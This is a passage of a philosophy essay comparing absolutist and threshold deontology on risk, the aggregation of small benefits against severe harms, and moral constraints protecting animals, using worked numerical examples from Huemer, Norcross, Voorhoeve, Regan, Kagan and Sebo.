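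In earlier work, Lee-Stronach avoided this by also ignoring very small probabilities. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects that the results then depend on how the possible outcomes are divided up. Boris and Doris each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so he can't ignore that outcome. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, containing 99 and 101 civilians, and each has a 0.2% chance of being hit. She ignores both outcomes and fires.

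Lee-Stronach's other surviving theory limits how much good can count against a wrong. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, by Lazar and Lee-Stronach, defends absolutism along these lines using ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Killing someone for certain is then wrong no matter how many people it saves, but a risk of up to 10% can be worth taking.

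This is the most attractive absolutist position on risk, but it handles the two skiers oddly. Suppose that saving *n* lives is worth 100 × *n*/(*n* + 10). Saving ten people is then worth 50, and a 4% risk of killing an innocent person counts for 40 against it, so shooting one skier is permissible. Saving twenty people is worth only about 67, while the risk from shooting both skiers counts for 80, so shooting both is impermissible. The theory doesn't contradict itself, because the second shooting is no longer permissible "whether or not" the first takes place. But it avoids the contradiction only because saving the second group of ten is worth about 17 once the first group is safe, and people in the second group could reasonably ask why saving them counts for so much less.

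Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If someone tortures a child to make a whole society happy, the happiness gives the act little or no moral value. An absolutist can plausibly say this about benefits that come from wrongdoing, but it doesn't explain why rescuing one group should make it less valuable to rescue another, especially when the shooter has probably done nothing wrong. In his thesis, Lee-Stronach says the approach needs a principled account of whether to judge acts one at a time or in sequence.

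### Whether threshold deontology does better

A threshold deontologist can treat risk more simply. Huemer suggests that if the reason against certainly breaking a constraint has a weight of *W*, the reason against a probability *p* of breaking it has a weight of *p* × *W*. She can discount uncertain benefits in the same way. If an act has a probability *p* of causing harm *h* and a probability *q* of securing a good *B*, and her threshold is a multiple *m* of the harm, she permits the act if and only if:

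*q* × *B* ≥ *p* × *m* × *h*

If the threshold deontologist uses a multiplier of 50, a 4% risk of killing an innocent person requires saving 0.04 × 50 = 2 people. Shooting one skier saves ten, so it is permissible. If the shot had only a 10% chance of stopping the avalanche, it would save one person on average and would be impermissible. Shooting both skiers requires saving four people and saves twenty, so it is also permissible. In general, if each of several independent acts passes this test, all of them together pass it. She can also accept the conclusion of Tarsney's argument, since killing ten people to save 10,000 is well past her threshold.

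This works only if the threshold is a simple multiple. Suppose instead that it is a fixed surplus of 49 lives for each act that kills anyone, so that killing one person requires saving 50. Imposing a 1% risk of killing one person then requires saving half a life on average, so a thousand separate acts of this kind require saving 500 lives. A single act that imposes all thousand risks will kill about ten people, and requires saving only about 59. If 200 people would be saved in total, and each risk contributes equally, every separate act is wrong but the combined act is permissible, which is the accumulation problem in reverse.

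A threshold deontologist who gives no weight to enjoyment faces an even worse problem. Suppose she wants to drive to a party, and the trip has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing a pedestrian. If only preventing harm counts, *B* is zero and the trip is wrong, just as it is for an absolutist who forbids all risk. Huemer's argument implies this result because it applies to every view with a lexical priority, whether or not the view is absolutist about constraints.

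She could get to the party by giving enjoyment a little weight or by ignoring tiny risks. She could also adopt a principle from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that permits exposing someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, so they might accept a system that lets other people drive. This is more promising than a bare numerical cutoff, although Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson doesn't explain what makes a risk part of such a system. The system is also hard to justify to the few pedestrians who die so that many other people can save time.

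Discounting benefits by their probability can also justify the certain killing of an innocent person as part of a plan that will almost surely fail. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people is worth 1,000 lives on average, which is enough to justify the killing with a multiplier of 50. This strengthens McMahan's worry about torture, since an interrogator would only have to show that a catastrophe would be enormous, not that it is likely. A threshold deontologist could require the benefit to be reasonably probable, but she would then need a threshold for probability as well.

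Some deontologists, including Tenenbaum in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argue against multiplying a wrong by its probability at all. One reason to doubt this method is that recklessly endangering someone may wrong her even if she comes to no harm. The formula leaves this wrong out because it treats a risk as only a mixture of harmful and harmless outcomes. A threshold deontologist could count recklessness as a separate wrong, but she would have to decide how much weight to give it.

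### What tolerating risk commits an absolutist to

An absolutist who permits some risk for the sake of benefits is already making a quantitative trade-off. Suppose her risk threshold is 5%, and below it she compares the expected number of innocent people killed with the number saved. If she shoots a thousand skiers who each have a 4% chance of being innocent, she will kill about forty innocent people and save 10,000. She can still refuse to kill one person she knows to be innocent, even to save the same 10,000. But she can't defend the refusal by saying that innocent lives can never be weighed against benefits, because she weighed about forty of them against 10,000 others when she decided to shoot the skiers.

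The table compares her advice about a single skier with that of a threshold deontologist whose multiplier is 50. The numbers in brackets are how many people the threshold deontologist thinks the shooting would have to save.

| Chance that the skier is innocent | People saved | Absolutist | Threshold deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | Shoot | Don't shoot (2) |
| 4% | 10 | Shoot | Shoot (2) |
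| 15% | 10 | Don't shoot | Shoot (7.5) |
| 30% | 10 | Don't shoot | Don't shoot (15) |
| 100% | 100 | Don't shoot | Shoot (50) |

In the first row, the absolutist is more permissive than the threshold deontologist. She could avoid this by requiring benefits to be much larger than harms even below her risk threshold, as Huemer notes she can. If she also used a multiplier of 50 there, the two would agree about every risk below 5%.

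Absolutists and threshold deontologists would still disagree when an act is likely to wrong someone and the benefit is very large. Moore thinks interrogators almost never face such choices. Many harmful acts have only a small chance of hurting any particular victim, which makes these choices rarer. But a threshold deontologist who multiplies benefits by their probability can count ones that will probably never arrive, which makes the choices more common. An absolutist may also judge a farmer and a customer differently, because the farmer knows that the hens will suffer, while the customer has only some chance of changing how many hens the farmer keeps.

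## Whether many small benefits can add up to justify severe suffering

Suppose that making one being suffer severely gives each of a million people a mild pleasure, and that the suffering is 10,000 times as bad as each pleasure is good. If the pleasures add up, their total is 100 times the harm, so a threshold deontologist with a multiplier of 50 permits the act. A higher multiplier only means that more people have to benefit. If the harm is *h*, each pleasure is *b* and the multiplier is *m*, reaching the threshold takes *m* × *h*/*b* people. That number is finite whenever *m* is, so enough mild pleasures can pass any finite threshold, and only an absolutist will always object.

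If the pleasures can't be added together across people, nobody gains more than a ten-thousandth of what the victim loses, and adding a billion customers doesn't change that. A threshold deontologist would then refuse as firmly as an absolutist, even if the threshold only required benefits twice as large as the harm.

She could also refuse by giving enjoyment no weight. But curing a slight headache prevents a harm, so she would still have to count the curing of a million slight headaches. A limit on adding up benefits excludes them because they are small, whether they are pleasures or relief from pain.

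### The transmitter room

The best-known case against adding up small benefits comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes the passage. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a large audience is watching a World Cup match that won't end for another hour. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks Jones's colleagues should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

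Bertram jokes that Scanlon's appeal to commonly held convictions fails, although some Harvard philosophers might act now. The intuition is probably more common than that. Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation* reports three experiments with 383 participants and finds that intuitions supporting a limit on aggregation are widespread. This doesn't show that the intuitions are correct, but it does mean that Scanlon isn't relying on an unusual one.

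If the viewers' pleasures add up, it also matters how good the match is. *Moral categories and consequentialism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that the audience mistakes Jones's accident for a slapstick routine and enjoys it very much. Their laughter would then be a reason to leave him there.

Jones's colleagues would only be allowing him to suffer. If the viewers' enjoyment can't justify that, it certainly can't justify attaching him to the equipment. But benefits that justify allowing a harm may not justify causing it. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, points out that someone could think we should cure enough headaches rather than save one life, and still deny that we may kill a person to cure them. Full aggregation is therefore compatible with constraints, but it makes their thresholds much easier to reach.

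*The lightcone solution to the transmitter room problem*, another forum post, concerns whether there could physically be enough viewers to outweigh Jones's suffering. If there couldn't, the absolutist and the threshold deontologist would agree in practice even if small pleasures added up. But as a reply objects, there is no obvious reason to think the required number is impossibly large, especially since Jones's pain is not the worst imaginable. With the ratio of 10,000 and a multiplier of 50, 500,000 viewers would be enough, far fewer than watch a World Cup final.

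### Limits on adding up

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson holds that when a right is at stake, benefits to different people do not sum. Infringing the right is permissible only if at least one person gains sufficiently more than the right's holder loses. A million mild pleasures fail this test. Killing one person to save a million lives also fails, because each of the million gains only what the victim loses. Taken strictly, the test is therefore absolutist about killing. It leaves room for a threshold only with lesser wrongs, such as bruising someone to save another person's life.

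The philosopher John Taurek applied a similar idea even where nobody's rights are at stake. Munoz (2022) explains in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* that Taurek denied that five people's headaches are worse than a sixth person's, or that the survival of five is better than that of one. Taurek's view takes the separateness of persons very seriously, but the utilitarian page *Separateness of persons* reasonably replies that an art collector can value every painting separately, and regret losing one, while still thinking the loss worthwhile if it saves several others.

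Most people who reject full aggregation want something less extreme than Taurek's view. Scanlon proposes that a smaller harm can be serious enough to be "relevant" to a larger one, in which case numbers matter. Otherwise people should prevent the larger harm, however many others face the smaller one. (Scanlon later remarked that he had been "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem, according to Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*.)

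Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, develops this into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would improve someone's well-being, and the worse off that person would be without it.
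4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. People should satisfy the largest total of relevant claims, counting each according to its strength.

The principle is meant to explain why many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm.

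Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. If the victim's claim has a strength of 10,000, claims weaker than 1,000 are irrelevant, so a million people's claims to a small pleasure, each with a strength of 1, count for nothing. If hurting the victim would instead spare a million people an illness, and each of their claims has a strength of 2,000, all of them count, and their combined strength is 200,000 times that of the victim's claim.

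Voorhoeve's principle is about whom to help, but a threshold deontologist can use the same test to decide what counts toward *B*. She will then refuse to cause severe suffering for mild pleasures, whatever the multiplier, but still permit causing it to prevent a large enough disaster. Many people who accept a threshold probably have this view in mind.

### From headaches to lives

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends the unpopular claim that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to stop some finite number of minor headaches. Norcross is a consequentialist, so the main task is to show that enough headaches would be worse than a death:

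1. There is some misfortune short of death, such as a severe mutilation, that is worse than one death if enough people suffer it.
2. For each misfortune on the way down from there to a mild headache, there is a slightly milder one that is worse if enough more people suffer it. For example, enough sprained ankles are worse than a smaller number of broken ankles, and enough headaches are worse than those sprains.
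3. If one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third.
4. Some number of mild headaches is therefore worse than one death.

The number of people needn't be astronomical. Suppose it takes twenty steps to get from one person's severe suffering to a mild discomfort, and that doubling the number of people at each step more than makes up for the reduction in severity. The chain then ends with 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, people.

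Someone who rejects the first step in the chain must think that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. It seems even less plausible to reject a later step, for instance by claiming that one broken ankle is worse than any number of sprains.

The third step, transitivity, is also hard to give up. Norcross imagines a driver who can send a runaway trolley down any of three tracks. It will kill one person on the first, break a million people's legs on the second, or give ten billion people mild headaches on the third. Suppose the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches are worse than the broken legs, and the death is worse than the headaches. Whichever track the driver picks, another would have been better. Doing nothing is worst of all, because the trolley's three cars will then separate and go down all three tracks.

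Norcross also argues that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, but few people think the government is obliged to impose one, even though the main benefit of faster driving is convenience. Not all the victims chose to take the risk, since some are children and others die from air pollution without going near a car. The fact that most people benefit from fast roads doesn't set this case apart either, since it would still seem wrong to kill one of the headache sufferers after curing her own headache.

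The obvious remaining difference is that people who set speed limits don't intentionally kill anyone. Norcross replies that this difference could rule out killing someone to prevent headaches only if intentional killing were worse than letting any number of people die, even everyone on Earth. An absolutist would reject the assumption that the wrongness of killing depends on how bad the outcome is. As Norcross acknowledges, a deontologist can agree that the headaches are worse than the death and still refuse to kill.

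*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) gives a shorter argument that avoids the long chain. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because on average five of them would die. It is also better for five million people to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for twenty-four hours. So one death is better than five million such headaches. This argument is more persuasive than the chain, because people run comparable risks for small conveniences. But someone who looks only at the risk to each individual, as Aboodi and colleagues do with the skiers, might reject the first comparison and prefer five million tiny risks to one certain death.

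An absolutist can accept both of Norcross's rankings and still forbid killing an innocent person to prevent headaches. The rankings are harder for a threshold deontologist to accept. Suppose she permits killing one innocent person to prevent harm at least as bad as fifty deaths. If five million day-long headaches are worse than one death, then on full aggregation 250 million are worse than fifty deaths, so she has to permit killing an innocent person to prevent them.

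All the steps in these arguments involve harms, so they don't show that mild pleasures can justify severe suffering. That requires a further step from headaches to missed pleasures. The step isn't very large, since many people would put up with a slight headache to hear a good concert. Someone who gives enjoyment no weight can reject this step, but she then has to explain why a trade that is sensible for one person is never acceptable when one person gets the headache and another gets the pleasure.

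### Trouble for limited aggregation

Tomlin objects that Voorhoeve's test of relevance is ambiguous when people in the same group have different amounts at stake. The test could require a claim to be strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, or with the strongest claim on either side. Suppose that severe impairment is relevant to death, that mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death, and that ten claims of one kind outweigh one claim of the next kind up.

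If whether a claim counts depends only on how it compares with the claims on the other side, adding people can change a decision in a bizarre way. Suppose rescuers can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment, and the case for saving the ten is slightly stronger. The rescuers then learn that one person facing mild impairment is with the dying person, and a billion people facing mild impairment are with the ten. The one person's claim counts because it competes with severe impairments, but the billion claims don't count because they compete with a death. The rescuers may therefore have to save the dying person's group instead.

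Comparing each claim with the strongest one on either side prevents this, but leads to a different problem. A lifeboat is on its way to 100 people facing mild impairment, because their combined claims outweigh those of ten people elsewhere facing severe impairment. The crew then hears that a dying person is with the hundred. Mild impairments are too minor to be relevant when compared with her death, so the hundred claims no longer count. The ten severe impairments outweigh one death, so the crew has to turn the boat around. It seems absurd that the presence of a dying person could be a reason to abandon her group.

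Joe Horton raised a related problem, which Hart illustrates with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Suppose that five lost limbs outweigh one death, that 1,000 lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia, and that lost fingers are irrelevant when weighed against death. Taken separately, these comparisons favour treating the limbs and the fingers. Now the hospital merges the wards and can treat either the dying person and the 100 people facing paraplegia, or the people who will lose a limb or a finger.

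If the hospital still treats the limbs and fingers, the problem is that the dying person would have won against the 1,000 fingers alone, yet her side loses when 100 people facing paraplegia join it and only five people facing lost limbs join the other. If the hospital instead treats the dying person and those facing paraplegia, merging the wards turns two losing groups into a winning one.

Hart thinks limited aggregationists should accept the second result. They can't avoid reversals of this kind, which Hart compares to a football team losing although each of its players is better than his opposite number. The match depends on how the players interact, and Hart thinks a dying person's claim can similarly affect how much a lost finger matters. The analogy shows that the reversal isn't a contradiction, but it is less convincing as an explanation, because everyone can see how football players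 interact, whereas Horton and other critics doubt that one person's death makes a stranger's finger matter less.

In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) describes a case where limited aggregation conflicts with what everyone involved would want. Without medicine, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. A captain carrying the medicine is lost in fog and knows only that her ship is near one island and can reach one other after a stressful delay. The possible pairs, with the nearer island first, are A and B, B and C, and C and A, all equally likely. Limited aggregation favours the farther island every time, since the arms outweigh the death, the fingers outweigh the arms, and the death outweighs the fingers. But each island is equally likely to be the nearer or the farther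 one, and help reaches the nearer one sooner, so every islander would prefer a captain who always went to the nearer island.

Defenders of limited aggregation have kept working on these problems. Mann replied to Tomlin in *The relevance view* (2021). In a thesis also called *The Relevance View* (2026), Mann argues that we have to understand reasons to help people by comparing two options at a time. This could explain why we should save the fingers rather than the arms, but prevent the death rather than save the fingers. In *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021), Wu replies to Horton's later arguments about risk and repeated decisions by rejecting the principles about choices over time that they depend on. But in a draft on the same subject, Wu treats the relevance view as a compromise and argues for choosing one of the extremes.

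These problems arise in mixed cases, not when one victim's suffering is weighed against a million identical pleasures. Real practices usually affect different people to very different degrees, so a threshold deontologist who relies on limited aggregation needs a solution. She could draw a fixed line and count only benefits that affect someone's basic ability to live a decent life. Mild impairments would then always count or never count, and the lifeboat would stay on course. But a harm just above the line would outweigh any number of harms just below it.

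### Giving severe suffering priority over pleasure

Some people give severe suffering lexical priority over pleasure, meaning that no amount of pleasure can outweigh it. This view is common among negative utilitarians, who think reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or is all that matters.

Brian Tomasik, who writes the website Reducing Suffering, considers whether it would be right to torture circus animals if this maximised happiness. He says a negative utilitarian would refuse, as a deontologist would, because pleasure cannot outweigh extreme suffering. But he is "definitely not a deontologist", and thinks it can be right to cause extreme suffering to prevent even more extreme suffering. For example, he supports clearing some wild habitats. Bulldozers crush small animals and others starve, but he expects the clearing to prevent far more suffering among the animals that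 would have lived there.

A negative utilitarian is therefore like a threshold deontologist who gives pleasure no weight and has a multiplier of 1. The table compares three people's advice on whether to make one person suffer severely. The threshold deontologist in the table has a multiplier of 50 and thinks small pleasures add up.

| Benefit | Absolutist | Threshold deontologist | Negative utilitarian |
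|---|---|---|---|
| A million mild pleasures | Forbid | Permit | Forbid |
| Sparing 2 people equal suffering | Forbid | Forbid | Permit |
| Sparing 60 people equal suffering | Forbid | Permit | Permit |

The negative utilitarian agrees with the absolutist about pleasure, but is more willing than the threshold deontologist to hurt one person to spare others.

Norcross's chain of pains is a serious objection to drawing a line between severe and mild suffering. The chain starts with torture, and each later pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts twice as long. The philosopher Larry Temkin suggested that two years of torture might score 7 for badness, while a hangnail could never score more than 1, however long it lasted. But if each pain in the chain is worse than the one before, the scores must keep rising above 7, so the chain can never reach a hangnail. Anyone who gives torture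 lexical priority must therefore say that, somewhere in the chain, doubling the length of a pain doesn't make up for a slight drop in its intensity.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson addresses such arguments in *Many-Valued Logic and Sequence Arguments in Value Theory* (2021). If it is vague which pains are severe, claims about borderline pains might be only partly true. Each step in the series could then be almost completely true while the conclusion is false. A negative utilitarian therefore doesn't have to name the exact step where the series fails, but she still has to accept that over some range of pains, longer durations gradually stop making up for lower intensity.

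Norcross also tries to show that minor misery can outweigh torture. A very long, mostly blissful life could be worth living even if it included two years of torture. A life of tasteless food, a tedious job, unfulfilling relationships and a permanent hangnail might not be worth living, which would make it the worse life. This argument will not persuade someone like Tomasik, who denies that the blissful years can make up for the torture. But it shows how much people must accept to hold that view, since many would choose the blissful life for themselves.

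The problem of risk that Huemer raises for lexical priority also applies here, since almost any pleasant activity has some chance of causing severe suffering. In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), Martin Smith tries to solve it with a decision theory that measures value on several dimensions and allows people to ignore sufficiently small risks.

### What each view does to the gap

The final table covers the million mild pleasures again, on the assumption that the threshold deontologist gives enjoyment some weight. If she gives it none, she agrees with the absolutist about those pleasures on all three views.

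| View | A million mild pleasures against one being's severe suffering | Gap between the absolutist and the threshold deontologist |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | The pleasures total 100 times the harm, enough for a multiplier of 50 | Wide, because enough small benefits can reach any finite threshold |
| Limited aggregation | The pleasures are irrelevant and count for nothing, so no multiplier permits the act | None over trivial benefits, but they still disagree when causing the suffering would prevent enough serious harm |
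| No aggregation | The largest single benefit is a ten-thousandth of the harm, far below any threshold | Very narrow, because they disagree only when one individual would gain much more than the victim loses |

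## Whether the rules protect animals, and how strongly

Many people who would refuse to make a person suffer so that a million others can have a mild pleasure would accept doing this to a pig. They might think that a pig's suffering counts for less than a person's, or that the constraint against causing suffering protects pigs only weakly or not at all.

These reasons affect the threshold differently. Let *w* be how much a pig's suffering counts compared with equal suffering in a person, and let *m* be the multiplier for harming a pig. Harming a pig by *h* to benefit people by *B* is then permissible if *B* ≥ *m* × *w* × *h*. If the benefits go to other pigs, they count for less too, so *w* appears on both sides and cancels out:

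*w* × *B* ≥ *m* × *w* × *h*, and so *B* ≥ *m* × *h*

If *w* is a tenth and *m* is 5, someone may hurt one pig to spare five other pigs the same pain, or to spare one person half as much pain. Only *m* affects whether someone may hurt one pig to spare others, so philosophers who want to know whether constraints protect animals often ask about killing one animal to save several of the same species.

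For an absolutist, changing either number makes no difference. If an absolute rule covers pigs, no benefit is large enough to justify breaking it, however little pigs count, and if it doesn't cover them, it gives them no protection. An absolutist could forbid only some kinds of harm, for instance by banning the torture of pigs but not painless killing, but the ban on torture would still hold however large the benefit.

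### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considered the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that tells people to maximise total happiness. On this hybrid view, animals' happiness counts towards the total along with everyone else's, but strict constraints protect only human beings. People may therefore harm an animal for the sake of other animals or people whenever the benefits are greater than the animal's loss.

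The multiplier for harming a pig is therefore 1. An absolutist and a threshold deontologist who both accept the hybrid view will agree about every trade-off that involves only harm to pigs, because neither applies a constraint to such harm.

Some philosophers have found the view obvious. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, quote Thomson's remark that it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five. Kagan similarly expects most people to approve of killing one rabbit if that is the only way to save five others, even though they condemn the surgeon who kills one patient to save five.

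Even a multiplier of 1 rules out some harm to animals. Nozick imagined someone who enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but can only do so where the swing would smash a cow's head. The person enjoys the swing, not hurting the cow, but that pleasure hardly justifies smashing its head. Nozick asked whether the extra pleasure of eating meat rather than something else justifies harming animals any better.

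Nozick didn't endorse the slogan. He doubted that utilitarianism was adequate even for animals, and as Kahane and Caviola point out, he suggested that constraints might not be absolute even for people and might be weaker still for animals. He also considered beings from another galaxy who were as far above people as people are supposed to be above animals. If a gap of that size justifies people in sacrificing pigs for their own benefit, it might equally justify those beings in sacrificing people.

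### Equal rights and the dog in the lifeboat

Tom Regan rejected any such ranking in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that many animals, including normal adult mammals, are "subjects of a life", meaning roughly that they have beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of their own. He thought all such beings have equal inherent value and an equal right to respectful treatment, so nobody may treat one as a resource for others. This made him as strict as any absolutist about using animals. He held that it is wrong to raise a pig for meat, or to infect it to develop a vaccine, however many people or pigs would benefit. He accepted that rights can sometimes give way, for instance in self-defence, but never just because the total benefit is large.

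He needed further rules for conflicts in which innocent beings will suffer whatever anyone does. If the possible harms are comparable, people should harm the few rather than the many. If some would be harmed more than any of the others, people should spare them, however many others there are.

Regan applied the second rule to a lifeboat carrying four normal adults and a dog, with room for only four of them. He thought the dog should go overboard, because it would lose fewer opportunities for satisfaction by dying than any of the people would. He said the number of dogs makes no difference, so the survivors should throw even a million dogs overboard to save the four people.

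Equal rights can therefore be worse for animals than adding up harms. A utilitarian who thought a person's death was a thousand times as bad as a dog's would save the million dogs rather than the four people, because the dogs' deaths would be 250 times as bad in total. On Regan's view, the total doesn't matter because no single dog would lose as much as any of the people would.

Regan denied that the lifeboat case could justify experiments. The dog in the lifeboat is already in danger, and some of the occupants have to die. A laboratory pig is in no danger until researchers endanger it, and Regan thought that nobody may transfer people's risks to a pig that hasn't chosen to take them. The distinction is reasonable, but throwing the dog overboard still kills it. Regan's absolute prohibition therefore covers only using animals, which is narrower than harming them.

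### Weaker rights for animals

Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, defends a position between Nozick's slogan and Regan's equal rights. The argument is short:

1. The features that make a being matter morally come in degrees.
2. Unless there is some special reason why not, a being that has more of these features counts for more.
3. People have more of them than animals do, and some animals have more than others.
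4. So people have a higher moral status than animals, and some animals have a higher status than others.

Regan would reject the second step. It isn't obvious that a being's pain matters more because the being is good at planning.

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Kagan applies the idea to constraints. An absolutist who gives a fish the same protection as a person must forbid killing a fish to save a person's life. A threshold deontologist might seem to avoid this easily, since a person loses much more by dying than a fish does. If the person's loss is a thousand times as large, saving the person far exceeds a threshold of 50 times the harm to the fish.

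Kagan replies that deontologists don't calculate thresholds this way when only people are involved. Someone with a week to live loses about a 2,600th of what someone with fifty years to live would lose, but few deontologists would permit killing the first person to save the second. The wrongness of a killing can't depend only on how much the victim loses, so the *h* in *T*(*h*) has to measure more than that loss. Kagan proposes that *h* depends partly on the victim's status, and that a fish's lower status makes killing it easier to justify. Kagan isn't a deontologist, but is setting out what deontologists should believe.

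Kagan admits that this position has drawbacks. People with very severe cognitive impairments would have a lower status than other people, although Kagan raises it somewhat on the grounds that they could have been persons with the usual abilities. Ordinary adults also differ in their abilities, so some might count slightly less than others. To avoid this, Kagan proposes only a few broad levels of status, with all ordinary adults on the same one. But then a small difference in ability can put one animal a whole level above another, and someone has to decide where each level begins.

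Kagan calls the current treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", but says that the book does not contain the arguments needed to prove this. Those arguments would have to include some numbers. If a pig's suffering counts for a tenth as much as a person's and the multiplier is 5, people may hurt a pig to prevent half as much suffering in a person. If it counts for a thousandth as much, they may hurt the pig to prevent a two-hundredth as much. A hierarchy is compatible with both figures, and the second would permit a great deal of what Kagan condemns.

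### Attempts to defend the line

Kagan also rejects the hybrid view, because autonomy and other features that might qualify a being for the protection of constraints come in degrees, and many animals have them to some degree. Streiffer and Killoren (2023), in *Three and a half ways to a hybrid view in animal ethics*, look for a better reason to limit constraints to people. They find serious problems with every argument they consider, though they think the arguments deserve more work.

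Kagan thinks people are more autonomous than animals because people's preferences reach further into the future and cover more of their lives. Streiffer and Killoren object that a woman would then become less autonomous every year, as the time she had left to plan for got shorter. A monk who cared only about a few religious duties would also be much less autonomous than an aesthete with detailed opinions about everything. They suggest an argument that works even if pigs are as autonomous as people:

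1. Something has moral value because it is good for an individual only if that individual is able to value it.
2. Pigs can't value their autonomy, since they have no concept of it, but people can value theirs.
3. So people's autonomy has a moral value that pigs' autonomy lacks.
4. This value is irreplaceable, in the sense that preserving more of it elsewhere doesn't justify destroying it.
5. Everything of value in a pig's life is replaceable.
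6. So it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but permissible to kill one pig to save five.

The fifth step is doubtful because friendship seems as irreplaceable as autonomy, and pigs seem to have friends. The argument may also exclude newborn babies, who have no concept of autonomy either.

A second argument appeals to people's deep commitments. Suppose every person and animal is entitled to whatever treatment would be best overall, except that others may treat them worse if their own deep commitments call for it. Five sick pigs have no commitment that forbids killing a sixth pig to save them, so they are entitled to be saved. But people who see themselves as ends, in Kant's sense, are arguably committed to opposing killing one person to save five, even when they are among the five.

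Streiffer and Killoren acknowledge that this would be a strange thing to tell five people who were begging for help. The argument also gives the wrong result when the beneficiaries are animals. Pigs have no commitment to letting themselves die for a person's sake, so if a runaway trolley threatened enough pigs, someone would have to push a person in front of it to save them, which the hybrid view is supposed to forbid.

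Their remaining suggestion is that killing somebody creates a morally important relationship between killer and victim. To exclude pigs, a defender of the hybrid view would have to show that animals can't be in such relationships, which many pet owners would dispute. If the reason is that animals don't understand these relationships, then newborn babies can't be in them either.

### One theory with different practical rules

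Sebo (2022), in *Kantianism for humans, utilitarianism for nonhumans?*, tries to keep what is attractive about the slogan without drawing a fundamental line between people and animals. On this view, a single theory explains what makes acts right, and people follow different practical rules in different situations because those rules help them do what the theory requires.

Sebo thinks utilitarians and believers in rights should both end up with a range of rules. A utilitarian might adopt strict rules against harming people because calculating case by case leads to biased mistakes. Someone who believes in rights with thresholds might have to weigh total welfare when making public policy, because every option harms somebody. Individual people usually have more at stake than individual ants and are easier to deal with one at a time. Sebo therefore thinks rules about people should mostly concern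 individual rights, rules about ants should mostly concern their total welfare, and rules about mice should fall somewhere in between.

These rules could still give animals a lot of protection. Sebo suggests there may be reason to save a million mice rather than one person. Even if someone may save the person instead, it doesn't follow that they may kill a million mice to do so. Sebo concludes that the way people now use animals for food and research is wrong.

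Sebo also argues that large policies will regularly exceed the thresholds for overriding people's rights, because they affect so many people and animals. That is true if the threshold is a fixed surplus of benefit over harm, but a threshold set as a multiple of the harm is no easier to reach on a larger scale. Sebo's example of a harm that might be acceptable, harming a million to help a billion, helps 1,000 for each one harmed.

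Sebo also objects that we can't use a basic hybrid view to decide whether to kill one person or 10,000 dogs when there is no other choice. If the constraint protecting people is absolute, the answer seems clear enough, since killing the dogs doesn't break that constraint. The objection is stronger against a hybrid view with a threshold, whose defenders have to say how many dogs' lives it takes to override one person's right, which requires a common scale.

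The table shows how many others an act must spare a day of severe pain before it is permissible to inflict the same pain on one pig that isn't already in danger. The fourth row uses a multiplier of 5 and gives a pig's pain a tenth of the weight of a person's.

| Position | People spared | Other pigs spared |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's slogan | 2 | 2 |
| Regan's equal rights | No number is enough | No number is enough |
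| Equal status with a multiplier of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Weaker rights, as Kagan suggests | 1 | 5 |
| Sebo's practical rules | No fixed number | No fixed number |

An absolutist about people could accept Nozick's slogan or Regan's view of animal rights, but not the positions in the third and fourth rows. A threshold deontologist could accept any row except Regan's. If both adopt Nozick's slogan, they might agree completely about pigs. If the absolutist follows Regan and the threshold deontologist follows Kagan, they will disagree even when hurting a pig would spare only one person.

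### Experiments on sacrificing animals

In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) tested whether the hybrid view matches ordinary moral judgement. They ran ten studies with 4,662 participants, most of them Americans recruited online. In the main scenario, a rare virus is about to kill 100 individuals, and finding a vaccine requires fatally infecting ten healthy individuals of the same species who would otherwise live. Participants rated infecting the ten from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right), with 4 meaning neither right nor wrong.

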